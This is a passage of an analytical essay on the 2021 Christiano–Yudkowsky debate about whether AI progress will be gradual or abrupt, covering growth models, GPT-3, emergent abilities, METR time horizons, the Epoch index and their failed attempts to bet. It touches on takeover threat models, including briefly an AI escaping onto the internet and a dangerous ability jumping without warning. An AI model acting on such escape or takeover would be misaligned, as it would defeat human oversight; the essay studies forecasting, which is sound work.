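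Shah's approach seems reasonable as long as the conclusion doesn't depend mostly on the starting figure, but here it depends on it a lot. A reader, Nuño Sempere, looked at 50 technologies, from aviation to roller coasters, that he considered a random enough sample, and judged that 12 of them, or 24 percent, plausibly had a big discontinuity. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a summary written for a competition at UC Berkeley, cites this figure alongside Shah's 5 percent. Evidence that is four times as likely if AI will develop discontinuously as if it won't would raise a starting estimate of 5 percent to 17 percent, and one of 24 percent to 56 percent.

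Sempere's figure of 24 percent is uncertain too, because his list rests on quick judgements rather than measurements. Shah disputed counting the transistor as a discontinuity, because the type that later took over was at first slower and less reliable than its rival. Sempere himself marked his account of the printing press as probably wrong. Without those two, the rate is 20 percent. Shah accepted 24 percent as a reasonable chance of a big discontinuity *at some point* in a technology's history, but thought the specific claim about AI deserved a far lower probability.

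Even the doubling test turned out to have precedents, though Christiano had said he chose it to be faster than anything in the historical record. A reader pointed out that in one long series of estimates of world output, there were two times around the agricultural revolution when output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. Christiano admitted he had been wrong, but he doubted the ancient figures and suspected that later revisions would make the growth look less abrupt.

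### Where does a field end?

A commenter asked whether the Wright brothers' field was powered aeroplanes or flight in general. The question got several replies, since Christiano's rule about crowded fields depends on the answer.

One reply was to look at every attempt, not only the successful ones. If startups as a group earned 100 percent a year while the rest of the economy earned 5 percent, investors would clearly be missing something. If startups earned 10 percent with the failures included, that would not be surprising. The commenter answered that this was a different question, because investors can be right on average even when the few projects that succeed make sudden jumps.

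Another reader proposed that the smoothness of progress depends on how much effort goes into finding discoveries and on whether the available discoveries are mostly small or include a few enormous ones. More effort makes progress smoother, but a field with a few enormous discoveries could still jump even with trillions of dollars behind it. The commenter suspected that smooth progress mostly attracts effort, rather than resulting from it. A field with plenty of small, profitable improvements attracts more people than one with a few enormous discoveries, because the work pays and people don't need to be exceptional to contribute. If that is right, crowding is a sign that recent progress has come in small steps, but it doesn't guarantee that the next step will be small.

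I think this is a serious problem for Christiano's argument from investment. A good test of the argument would be a case where people invested heavily because the stakes were high, before anybody knew what the discoveries would look like. The Manhattan Project is one such case, and it doesn't support his argument.

Christiano replied that new approaches can appear suddenly only at a certain scale, which shrinks relative to the field as the field grows. He thought most of the remaining apparent surprises in AI came from private projects that put in something like 20 person-years before announcing anything, and that even these were becoming rarer. He also asked whether the commenter really thought that a significant share of technological progress was abrupt.

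One commenter thought that new ideas usually change the rate of progress rather than causing an immediate jump, because the first version is often only slightly better than what already exists. Christiano said this seemed broadly compatible with his view, except that he believed new methods start out behind their rivals. By then the disagreement was largely about how much warning there would be. One reader on the gradual side expected that an outsider could pick out the winning technology at least three years before it transformed the world. That prediction doesn't depend on where anyone draws the boundary of a field.

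### Replacing precedents with models

One reader complained that the whole debate was *reference class tennis*, in which each side keeps answering the other's past cases with its own, and that it included too little causal modelling. Another compared the economic argument to judging whether a particle collider could destroy the world from its cost as a share of world output, instead of studying the physics.

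The complaint is a bit unfair, because both men had causes in mind. Yudkowsky used the example of a nuclear reactor. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, discussed the dispute in a 2022 essay and illustrated Christiano's explanation of human evolution with a company that has no sales department. When the company sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, but only because nobody had been trying to sell anything. That is a causal claim, and it gives a reason for excluding some precedents. But neither man wrote down a model with quantities that others could measure.

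Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy models how spending on chips and research raises the effective computing power of the largest training runs. That lets AI do a larger share of human work, which speeds up both the research and the economy that pays for it. The main unknown is how much more effective computing power it takes to go from AI that could do 20 percent of cognitive work to AI that could do all of it. Davidson's best guess was about 10,000 times as much. To cover that gap in three years, effective computing power would have to grow more than twentyfold every year. At the same pace, a tenfold gap would take about nine months. Nobody has measured the gap, and anyone estimating it has to decide how much to infer from cases like the difference between chimpanzee and human brains.

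Davidson later moved to Forethought, a research group in Oxford, where he and Daniel Eth looked at a narrower question in 2025. Suppose AI takes over all the work of improving AI software while the stock of chips stays fixed. Progress could then speed up, because better software means more and better researchers, or slow down, because the remaining improvements are harder to find. Their key parameter, *r*, is the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort to date doubles. If research effort grows in proportion to the quality of the software, each doubling takes

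2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

Davidson and Tom Houlden, also in 2025, took r to be between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. Each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last if r is 0.4, 11 percent less time if it is 1.2, and about 40 percent less if it is 3.6. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that such an acceleration would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten.

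The formula also shows that the simple sequence from the 2021 chats was very optimistic about research. Each doubling took half as long as the one before, which would require r to be infinite, meaning that improvements never get harder to find. If r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about three years, compared with just under one year in the simple sequence. The starting speed matters as much as the rate of acceleration, since with the same r, ten doublings take only about six months if the first takes one month.

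As with Yudkowsky's reactor, there is a threshold, but if r is only slightly above 1, the acceleration is slow at first, much as Christiano expected. The outcome also depends on whether more researchers help when the chips for their experiments are limited. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this in 2025 from the spending of leading AI companies. In one version of their calculation, researchers could readily make up for a shortage of computing power. In another, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, they could hardly do so.

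These models still depend on a choice of reference class. The estimates of r come from how quickly past software improved as people put more work into it, so somebody has to decide which programs and which years resemble AI research done by AI. The models make that choice explicit, and other people can revise r as new data come in. The models also assume smooth progress. If a single discovery suddenly gave AI a new kind of ability, as Yudkowsky thought might happen, nobody could have predicted it from a value of r estimated from earlier software.

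## Was the progress of language models smooth or abrupt?

By 2021 AI had its own track record to argue about, and language models were a large part of it. Much of the argument about that record took place in late November 2021, in the comments under the first log, and centred on GPT-3.

OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that a neural network learns), 117 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word in text from the internet, but Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, describes in his essay on the *scaling hypothesis* how it could do arithmetic, translate, unscramble anagrams and solve the analogy questions from American college entrance tests. It needed only a few examples in its prompt and no further training.

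### One or two years ahead of trend

Christiano wrote that GPT-3 was much closer to what he had expected than to what Yudkowsky had. Matthew Barnett, a reader who wrote questions for the forecasting site Metaculus, backed him up with a graph of *perplexity*, which measures how badly a language model predicts text. If a model gives the N words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, its perplexity is

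(1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_N)^(1/N).

A model that always gave the right word a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20, and a lower perplexity is better. Barnett used the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text taken mostly from *The Wall Street Journal*. Other readers quoted Penn Treebank perplexities of 35.8 for GPT-2 and 20.5 for GPT-3, so GPT-3 typically gave the right word about 1.75 times the probability that GPT-2 did.

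Barnett thought this was a discontinuity, though not a very shocking one, because ordinary progress would have reached the same point in another year or two. Christiano's estimate for AlphaGo Zero was about ten years. Barnett supposed that OpenAI had seen a chance to put far more computing power into a language model than anyone else had. At first he also credited OpenAI's marketing for the excitement, but he took back the word "marketing" after Branwen pointed out that OpenAI had put the paper online without a blog post or even a tweet.

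Branwen was willing to grant the two years but asked why they mattered, since perplexity didn't predict which abilities would appear. Using a related measure, bits per character, he said it wasn't obvious why a model scoring 0.80 would be useful when one scoring 0.90 was largely useless and one scoring 0.95 was a laughable toy. He argued that OpenAI's researchers may have had faith in bigger models, but in 2015 they couldn't have predicted that interesting behaviour would start at around a billion parameters and become much more impressive at around a hundred billion.

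He made the point with an imaginary interview. The interviewer asks a forecaster what score a model would need before it could hack computers and escape onto the internet, when it will learn from a few examples, which ability will come next, and how good it has to be to support a multi-billion-dollar company. The forecaster can extend the trend line but doesn't know the answer to any of these questions.

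Branwen also thought the line was straight because long-run progress is a stack of S-shaped curves, in which each new method improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off. If no new method followed, progress would stop. He believed the perplexity curve looked smooth because it averaged hundreds or thousands of separate breakthroughs and plateaus. If so, you can infer very little about those individual changes from the smooth curve.

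Barnett answered that he was only claiming GPT-3 had been predictable on the measure he plotted. He said the lack of predictions about its abilities would count against Christiano's side only if people on that side had called those abilities impossible or very unlikely, and he hadn't seen anyone do so. He found it a bit suspicious that the smooth quantity was always easy to measure and the jumpy one always hard. He also cited a Google paper on chatbots that found a nearly linear relationship between perplexity and how sensible and specific people rated the replies. He admitted that arithmetic might be an exception but expected such exceptions to be rare.

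The chatbot result shows that Branwen overstated his case, since perplexity can predict some things people care about. But somebody has to measure the relationship first, and nobody had done so for most of the abilities on Branwen's list. When asked whether anyone had predicted in 2018 what GPT-2 and GPT-3 would be able to do at their sizes, Barnett said no, and added that this was a far more specific question than his own.

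Another reader, Edouard Harris, thought that some jumpy abilities, such as arithmetic, could be measured well. An ability may improve along a continuous curve, but laboratories increase the size of their models in large steps, so one step can move a model halfway up the curve. He said this had happened with GPT-3 and arithmetic. He worried that a dangerous ability might improve just as suddenly from one generation to the next, without warning.

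One reader defended the straight line in perplexity by comparing it to the falling price of transistors. Nobody could have predicted the date of the iPhone from that graph, but people could infer from it that more surprises of the same size were coming. Perplexity seems to have been about that useful to a forecaster in 2021, which is less than Christiano needed.

### The "shell game"

Yudkowsky said he had trouble betting with Christiano partly because he considered Branwen's questions the important ones but had no forecast for most of them. He asked whether the gradual view wasn't "sort of a shell game" in which visible abilities jump, someone points to an underlying trend that stayed smooth, and everyone is then told to expect AGI's visible effects to be gradual too. He said people want to know when humans will land on the moon, not whether human brain sizes have stayed on a million-year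 trend.

Christiano called this objection totally bogus. He was happy to forecast the jobs AI does, what people pay for it, or the results on any benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI systems) then in use, and he wasn't asking anyone to care about perplexity. If Yudkowsky thought these were the wrong measures, he could propose others, and if he couldn't, Christiano doubted that the objection meant much. Christiano agreed with Branwen that people had been surprised by how clever big language models seemed. But he thought the main lesson of GPT-3 was that a trend had continued after pessimists, on weak arguments, had expected it to break.

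Yudkowsky conceded that the kind of milestone he cared about, such as "GPT-3 started to be useful without retraining", is much easier to recognise afterwards than to specify in advance. Barnett pressed him to name a milestone on which progress would jump and to propose a bet. Yudkowsky said he was slightly hopeful about a neighbouring thread on theorem-proving, where he and Christiano gave their forecasts for the Mathematical Olympiad.

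The two had come close to the same problem during their first live argument. Christiano asked whether graphs of a model's errors against its size would look distinctive once a system found what Yudkowsky called the real core of generality. Yudkowsky asked in return whether the graphs had jumped when researchers adopted transformers. Christiano didn't think so. He said transformers had helped significantly, but not by much compared with making models bigger. Yudkowsky then said that a world-ending technology might also begin without a big jump on existing tasks, but improve much faster with scale on some unpopular task.

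Christiano's position is stronger on method. If the abrupt view is compatible with both smooth and jumpy graphs, then no graph of current systems can count against it. But his offer only covered things that people already measured or paid for, which in 2021 did not include an AI's ability to escape onto the internet.

### A forecast that jumps would become common

In the same thread, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, gave a forecast that fit neither side neatly. He expected many cases in which making a model 100 times larger would produce a disproportionate gain in some ability, or even a change in the kind of thing the model did. His median guess was at least 2 such cases in 2022 and at least 100 by 2030.

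He thought such jumps would be happening constantly by the time of any foom. Foom would be an unusually large jump that set off others, perhaps when a model learned to study on its own. He gave about one chance in three that everything else would then follow within a few days. He guessed that this was closer to Christiano's view but wasn't sure.

Early in 2022 Steinhardt made the case at greater length. In one of his examples, the few-shot translation score of GPT-3 family models rose from 5 to 25 out of 100 as the models grew from 100 million to 400 million parameters. He concluded that pure extrapolation undermines itself, because one of the trends to extrapolate is that breaks in trends are becoming more frequent. His evidence was four breaks, in about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and he acknowledged that he had probably remembered recent ones more easily.

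Another reader had seen preliminary results from BIG-bench, a collection of about 200 text tasks contributed by many researchers. Up to 10 billion parameters, each tenfold increase in model size added about the same amount to the average score. Beyond that, the average rose much faster, and scores on some tasks jumped from almost nothing to nearly human level. The reader thought a foom could start like this.

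One good reply was that contributors had probably sent in tasks that small models failed. Models would then start to succeed at many of these tasks at about the same size, and the average score would start to rise faster for that reason alone. The reader who had reported the results agreed that this was possible, since people had been trying to submit the hardest tasks they could imagine. The other good reply was that doing anything in the real world takes many skills. When one skill improves sharply, it stops being the bottleneck and another takes its place, so overall ability rises more smoothly than the individual skills unless they all jump together.

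### Atari in two hours

EfficientZero, the program Yudkowsky brought up on 3 November, wasn't a language model, but the argument about it also depended on the choice of measure. It learned Atari games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. DeepMind's MuZero used 20 billion, or 200 million in a more efficient version that replayed past frames. Yudkowsky said that if the result was true, it struck him as "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view as applied to modern AI. He considered this kind of research the closest to AGI and believed DeepMind had put substantial effort into it.

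Even the more efficient version of MuZero used 2,000 times as many frames as EfficientZero, but Yudkowsky warned from the start that the comparison was unfair because MuZero had reached a higher standard of play. Rohin Shah looked at the paper's figures, which put EfficientZero's scores at 2.7 or 2.8 times the previous best. Yudkowsky thought a ratio of scores was equally meaningless. He wanted to know how many frames the older method would have needed to play as well as the new one. That night he passed on Branwen's estimate that the more efficient version of MuZero would have needed about four times as many.

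Christiano replied the next day. He guessed that MuZero had been about twice as efficient as the best method of a year earlier, which had been about four times as efficient as the best one a year before that. He didn't think a fourfold gain after those two would be mind-blowing. On his numbers, efficiency had been growing by a factor of about 2.8 a year, so a fourfold gain would be 1.3 years of progress in one year, and even a tenfold gain would be 2.2 years' worth. He suspected that the true gain was more than fourfold, which made the result "at least possibly surprising", and he judged progress to be clearly faster than trend on about a third of the games.

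He also thought MuZero was the wrong program to compare EfficientZero with. The previous best program at learning from so little play came from a small academic group. It was better than MuZero at predicting what would happen next but lacked MuZero's method of searching ahead. Simply combining the two would have set a record. If DeepMind had tried as hard as the EfficientZero team and failed, he would have given a new project of the same size only a 10 to 20 percent chance of big progress, and its success would have counted somewhat against his view.

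Richard Ngo objected that DeepMind seemed to see learning from less data, and testing this on games, as part of the path to AGI. If so, its neglect of the problem was evidence against the idea that people invest heavily in whatever leads to AGI. Christiano put about even odds on DeepMind sharing his opinion that learning Atari in two hours was a dull problem with little resemblance to how people learn. Shah, who worked at DeepMind, was fairly confident that at least some of his colleagues disagreed with Christiano.

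Yudkowsky never got the refutation he had announced. By the end he was asking whether, if EfficientZero proved little because nobody was making money from Atari, the graph he had posted in October as evidence for Christiano also proved little, since most of the records on it weren't profitable either. Christiano answered that most things people work hard on improve gradually, and that whether EfficientZero favoured Yudkowsky depended on how much probability Yudkowsky had assigned to other surprises that never came. Christiano also said he would be very surprised if this paper turned out to be crucial for something large, like robotics. They moved on to machine translation without agreeing on what EfficientZero had shown.

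The fourfold estimate makes EfficientZero poor evidence for the abrupt view, but it doesn't answer Ngo's objection that a fairly obvious improvement that needed few resources had gone unused in a field that a leading laboratory cared about. Elizabeth Barnes, another participant, recalled people discussing the idea in about 2018.

### "Emergent" abilities and the choice of metric

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave a name to the problem Branwen had complained about. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. It contrasted these abilities with the predictable gains that scaling brings on many other tasks. In November 2022 Jason Wei published a list of 137 emergent abilities. On a generous count, the list passed Steinhardt's figure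 for 2030 within a year.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench appeared under two ways of scoring, neither of which gave credit for a nearly correct answer. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the right one, the jumps largely disappeared.

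The effect is easy to reproduce. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right independently with probability p. The chance of a perfect answer is p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The left column may show steady progress when plotted against model size, while the right column shows almost nothing and then a leap. Both graphs are accurate, and which one matters depends on the use. A translation with one clumsy word in ten is still useful, but a ten-step break-in that fails at the ninth step achieves nothing. So the 2023 reply weakens the claim that these abilities are unpredictable, because a forecaster who tracked the individual steps could have predicted the leap. It is much weaker evidence that the consequences of these abilities arrive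 gradually.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of this research, reports that finer, continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. One kind of jump appears when researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points. The runs fall into two groups, those that acquire the ability and those that don't. If one run in ten succeeds at a small size, five in ten at a larger size and nine in ten at an even larger size, the average rises gradually even though no individual model has partly acquired the ability. The survey also describes sudden reorganisations inside networks.

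This is close to Branwen's earlier guess that a smooth perplexity curve can be an average over things that aren't smooth. It matters to the takeoff debate because a laboratory trains one frontier model at a time, so it gets a single result rather than an average.

### Steady, then faster

Since the exchanges, researchers have developed better measures than perplexity. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long a task AI can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and recorded which tasks each model completed. For each model, they then fitted a curve relating the chance of success to the time people took. A model's *time horizon* is the task length, in human time, at which the curve gives a 50 percent chance of success.

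The length of the tasks that models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-2 could complete tasks of about 2 seconds and GPT-3 tasks of about 9 seconds. That is a little over two doublings in the fifteen months between them, so GPT-3 was almost exactly on trend. This supports Christiano's view less than it seems to, because nobody was plotting this measure in 2020, and Yudkowsky had predicted that somebody would always find a smooth graph afterwards.

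Results after March 2025 are a fairer test of the trend, because it had already been published. The best model in the original paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Seven-month doublings would have raised that to under three hours a year later. In February 2026, METR first estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours. The estimate was very rough (the range was 6 to 98 hours) because METR was running short of tasks hard enough for the model to fail. Even the low end is twice the horizon expected from the original trend. By then METR had revised its tasks and put the doubling time since 2023 at a little over four months, so horizons were growing by a factor of about 7 a year instead of 3.3. By late 2026 the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

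The other main measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, is produced by the research group Epoch AI and combines many benchmarks into one scale. In late 2025, Epoch found that the best score had been rising nearly twice as fast since about April 2024 as in the two years before. In September 2026, it found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, then set a record of 174, up from 169. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* (Epoch AI, November 2026) reported that this beat the earlier trend. Less than a week later, Epoch found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record.

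Five points is a little over four months of progress at 14 points a year. Some of that time had passed since the previous record, so the jump from one record to the next was smaller still. On both measures, progress was fairly steady until about 2023 or 2024 and has been faster since. Neither shows a break close to AlphaGo's. Anyone who simply extended the earlier trend would have underestimated later progress, but Christiano expected growth to accelerate, and the rapid tie is what he would expect in a crowded field. These results are also little evidence against Yudkowsky, who likewise expected ordinary trends to hold until near the end.

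A steady index can also coexist with abrupt changes in single abilities, and Epoch's method makes it possible to see how. It assumes that a model of capability C scores roughly

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

on a benchmark of difficulty D, where a measures how sharply scores respond to capability. Take two invented benchmarks. With a = 0.2, a rise from 10 to 90 percent takes 22 points, or about nineteen months at 14 points a year. With a = 1, it takes 4.4 points, which is less than four months.

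If the steep benchmark tested something dangerous, a forecaster would want to notice in time that scores had begun to rise. Going from 1 percent to 50 percent takes 4.6 points, so the step from 169 to 174 would have covered that rise between one record-holder and the next, as Harris feared. Nobody can estimate a benchmark's difficulty well until some model has begun to score on it.

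## Why did they not agree on a decisive bet?

Christiano and Yudkowsky spent hours in September 2021 looking for something to bet on and tried again in the November comment threads. They found one clear numerical disagreement, about the Mathematical Olympiad, but no bet that would have settled which of them was right about takeoff.

### Codex, Nvidia and 10 percent growth

On the first night, Christiano offered to bet about 2025. He said he mainly wanted a record so that people could later judge whether events had vindicated Yudkowsky. The first serious candidate for a bet was the income from OpenAI's Codex. Christiano expected it to climb quickly to some level below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he had no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it improved sharply in two years and programmers everywhere adopted it. He thought he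 might bet against a specific forecast by taking "literally anything else".

Christiano didn't want that bet because stagnation wouldn't surprise him either; only a big jump in value would. Yudkowsky then suggested that Christiano should win if income grew as a smooth exponential, and Yudkowsky if it was jumpier. But they couldn't say how to measure "jumpier", and both saw ways for income to stay smooth while ability jumped. Programmers might be slow to adopt even a much better tool, and competition might keep its makers from earning much of the value it produced.

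Christiano also predicted that the chipmaker Nvidia would do worse than other companies exposed to AI, because competition would reduce its very large markup. He had lost the same bet over the previous year, when his semiconductor shares rose 50 percent and Nvidia rose 70 percent. Yudkowsky had no competing forecast, but he said a wise reader should be impressed if Christiano beat the market. Christiano replied that Yudkowsky was free to predict the opposite, but that if he didn't, he couldn't say afterwards that the outcome had proved him right.

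Christiano proposed a bet on whether world output would grow by 10 percent in a single year before doom. He thought it very likely, and Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to achieve. They would have had to exclude a rebound from a pandemic year, but the main problem, as Christiano pointed out, was that Yudkowsky couldn't win until doom. Yudkowsky asked what people could observe before then that would support his view. Christiano suggested that machine learning might run into obstacles on the way to human-level performance, or that there might be a jump in some field people cared about, though he gathered that Yudkowsky didn't expect many of those. They agreed not to finalise anything until Yudkowsky had some way to come out ahead.

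Yudkowsky had got around part of this problem in an earlier bet with the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan paid him in advance, and Yudkowsky owes him twice as much, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030. Christiano could likewise have paid up front and received a larger sum after the first year of 10 percent growth. That would have dealt with the money, but they were arguing about whose forecasts people should trust, and trust can't be given in advance the way money can.

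### "You can name your topic"

On 21 September, Christiano and colleagues spent more than an hour on possible bets. Christiano said he would bet on any quantity or yes-or-no question that Yudkowsky named. He suggested benchmark scores, progress in robotics, wages, industry sizes, the price of computing power, and the economic value of language models in two, five or ten years. He also said his method was to extrapolate trends everywhere. Yudkowsky answered that any superforecaster could do that, and that he could do it too by asking one.

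Cotra thought the two sides' predictions had to differ somewhere before 2030, given how much sooner Yudkowsky expected the world to end. She asked him whether coding models would double or quadruple programmers' productivity before then, and whether anybody would train a model with 10 trillion parameters.

Yudkowsky did offer one general forecast, that AI would take less and less time to get from barely managing a narrow task to far surpassing every human at it, as he thought had happened between chess and Go. Christiano was keen and asked him to pick a field. For programming, Christiano suggested measuring how long AI took to get from doing the work of a $50,000-a-year engineer to doing that of a $500,000-a-year one, and Yudkowsky thought this measure would favour him.

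Yudkowsky then imagined how the bet would go. Somebody would collect the times for past tasks, and Yudkowsky would say they were getting shorter, as he had predicted. Christiano would forecast that they would keep getting shorter at the same rate, and Yudkowsky would have to agree, since a superforecaster would say the same. The next day, he described himself protesting "No that is MY trend", to no effect.

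Cotra next suggested betting on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. Christiano would have forecast the scores from how they rose with model size and how large he expected models to get, allowing for hard problems on which scores stay flat for a while and then rise. Yudkowsky said that if there were already two years of trend, he wouldn't necessarily predict a break in it. Cotra asked whether Yudkowsky would bet on six benchmarks instead of one, or against the method of extrapolating from model size instead of against Christiano personally, but he took up neither idea.

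Yudkowsky was more interested in a portfolio than a single bet. He wanted to buy insurance against many trends breaking upwards, if Christiano would sell it for less than Yudkowsky thought it was worth. Christiano said he would bet if Yudkowsky gave him any way to quantify how much broke upwards. Yudkowsky suspected that once the terms were concrete, he wouldn't want any that Christiano offered, because Christiano also accepted that something might break upwards. He added that even if he didn't buy the insurance, onlookers could learn from its price how unpredictable Christiano really thought the world was.

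Yudkowsky made a similar complaint using the stock market. Options that insure against a crash aren't cheap, because markets do sometimes crash. Yudkowsky thought that if Christiano expected smooth behaviour in the final days, he should be willing to sell cheap insurance against jumps now, but that he would only want to sell at the market price. Cotra didn't see why Christiano should value options below the market price, since he trusted markets more than Yudkowsky did. Yudkowsky answered that the future of AI should then behave like the market, with a real chance of wild events.

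Christiano replied that we know how often markets jump, so they could discuss that directly, and that jumps are much rarer than option prices suggest. One reason is that people value money more after a crash. If $100 is worth twice as much to buyers after a crash, they will pay about $6 for insurance that pays out $100 in a crash with a 3 percent chance of happening. Christiano offered Yudkowsky better than market odds on sharp *rises*. This confused Yudkowsky, who thought Christiano was the one expecting a boom. Christiano said he had already covered that possibility by buying shares in AI companies.

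The options argument doesn't seem to have helped much. Christiano never claimed that nothing jumps, so he had no reason to sell options on a jump for next to nothing. They disagreed about how often trends jump, and to bet on that they needed a list of trends and a definition of a jump.

### Forecasts to look back on

That evening, Yudkowsky proposed something he considered less virtuous than a proper bet. They would talk loosely about where AI was going over the next three years, and somebody would review what they had said afterwards. If one of them gave the other's forecast a thumbs-up, neither would get credit if it came true. Cotra wanted a spreadsheet because Discord transcripts are annoying to read. Yudkowsky expected that nobody would make one, and said they could pay somebody to turn the chat into a spreadsheet later.

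Christiano and Yudkowsky started straight away, but once Christiano had said how far he expected costs to fall when machines replaced workers, Yudkowsky could no longer give an estimate that wasn't influenced by his. They dealt with this small practical problem by hiding some of their later estimates behind spoiler tags.

Much of the conversation was about which events would show who was right. Yudkowsky said that Christiano clearly would be if Tesla were preparing to build a factory that could copy itself, including its mining, chips and solar panels. He would count spending of more than $50 billion on a single AGI project as weak evidence for Christiano's view, and $10 trillion as evidence of perhaps 20 to 1 in its favor. Christiano would start to suspect that Yudkowsky was right if AI looked very clever but added little value, if the AI industry grew slowly, or if changes to a model's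 design improved it as much as making it ten times larger.

They also considered a strict Turing test, in which a clever judge with some practice tries to tell an AI from a person. Yudkowsky didn't expect an AI to pass it before the end of the world, and Christiano didn't expect one to pass before world output had doubled in four years, so the test was no use as a bet.

Most of these signs had no date. If AI spending was still far below $10 trillion in September 2024, a reviewer couldn't count that against Christiano, because he had never said it would reach that level by then.

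### Theorems and translation

Carl Shulman, a researcher whom both men consulted, joined in later that evening. *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* starts with the question of how much intelligence is worth to an animal. Shulman cited claims that IQ correlates with success at work at 0.6 or more for scientists and doctors but at about 0.2 for simple manual jobs, which means it accounts for over a third of the variation in the first case and about 4 percent in the second. He supposed that intelligence would matter even less to an animal without hands, which would help explain why evolution produced so few clever species. He also went through industries where automation could spread with little interference from regulators. Yudkowsky questioned whether this style of thinking could have been used to predict the recent past.

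The next day, Christiano and colleagues went back to the portfolio. Cotra proposed betting that more than a certain number of performance measures in a basket would break above their trend within two or three years. She thought they could find somebody to do the legwork. Yudkowsky was nervous about how Christiano would define a break and what probabilities they would assign. He also expected benchmarks to stay on trend more reliably than real ability, because researchers aim at the benchmarks.

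Cotra then suggested looking for forecasts about machine learning where Yudkowsky would defer to the superforecasters and Christiano would bet against them. Christiano didn't know whether superforecasters published any. Shulman pointed to a Metaculus tournament of AI questions, but Christiano and Yudkowsky didn't choose one.

Yudkowsky thought they were trying to bet too early, and that they should start from their different pictures of the final days and work backwards. He asked whether Christiano would be uneasy if a machine proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, before economic growth took off. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that a machine would prove it before the world economy had sustained growth of 7 percent a year, and guessed that Yudkowsky's estimate was above 90 percent.

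With those numbers, a proof coming first would favour Yudkowsky by 2.7 to 1, and growth coming first would favour Christiano by 6.7 to 1. That would have been a good bet, but Yudkowsky explained that he was mostly confident the growth wouldn't come. He put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at maybe 65 percent if AGI was fairly far off, and 40 percent if it came within five years. So there was a good chance that neither would happen before the world ended, and the bet could never be settled. On 24 September Christiano added that an early proof wouldn't surprise him much anyway, because growth of 7 percent would come late enough to leave plenty of time for one.

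They made more progress that day on another idea for a bet. Christiano said he would be very surprised if, within a few years, one clever innovation improved results more than quadrupling the computing power. Yudkowsky expected more improvements that large. For a precedent, they looked at the paper that introduced transformers. Christiano read it as showing that transformers had reduced the computing power needed for English–German translation about a hundredfold and for English–French about tenfold. The hundredfold figure surprised him, and he counted it as evidence against his own view. He said it would also count significantly against him if DeepMind beat Google's translation researchers by a factor of ten in computing power the following year.

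Yudkowsky then invented a case to test this. In 2023, DeepMind releases a translation program that is nearly as good as a person, and a graph shows it matching the previous best results with a twelfth of the computing power for training. Christiano wanted to know how good Google's own translation was by then and whether the market for the new program was large compared with its research costs. Christiano also doubted that a real laboratory would supply such a clean comparison, because few people would spend ten times the cost of a large model rerunning the old method just to see whether it caught up. Christiano thought this was a good way to find a concrete disagreement, but the two stopped for the day without agreeing on terms.

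### Why the attempts failed

They did not agree on a decisive bet partly because both forecast the near future by extending trends, and each thought the present world looked much as his own view implied. Each therefore waited for the other to say something strange. Yudkowsky suggested that betting would be easier if they could see only the values for two successive years, without graphs, but both knew too much about AI for that.

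When Yudkowsky expected something unusual, he couldn't say where it would happen. Bensinger guessed in the comments that Yudkowsky spread his probability over many possible outcomes and gave few new events more than even odds. Yudkowsky said it would be very hard to find anything that he thought 75 percent likely within five years and Christiano only 25 percent. Betting on a basket of trends is the natural solution, because Yudkowsky would only have to say how many would break.

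They also cared about different measures of progress. In the comments, Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be especially surprised if machine translation or romantic chatbots suddenly became much more capable. Christiano answered in terms of money, guessing that machine translation was worth about $100 million a year and that its value would grow by a factor closer to two than to ten each year. Yudkowsky doubted that anybody could charge much for translation, however good it was, and asked about the number of users. Christiano expected that number to grow at a similar rate, but warned that it depended even more on how you counted.

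Every question they might bet on took research. On 4 November, Yudkowsky asked how surprised Christiano would be if a company released very good machine translation in 2022 and sold a lot of it for a while (Christiano and Yudkowsky). Christiano said he would first need to know how much Google worked on translation and how much it earned from it. Yudkowsky had decided not to put effort into learning to beat superforecasters in particular fields just to prove a point, and Christiano thought that was fair. Christiano also admitted that bets on numbers might mostly show who knew more numbers, not who had the better method.

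With more work, somebody could have solved several of these problems by defining a break, choosing fifty trends and looking up the figures. But no amount of work would have let Christiano and Yudkowsky settle their strongest disagreements early, such as whether there would be an economic boom before the end, and the biggest of them could only be settled in Christiano's favour.

### What eight small bets could show

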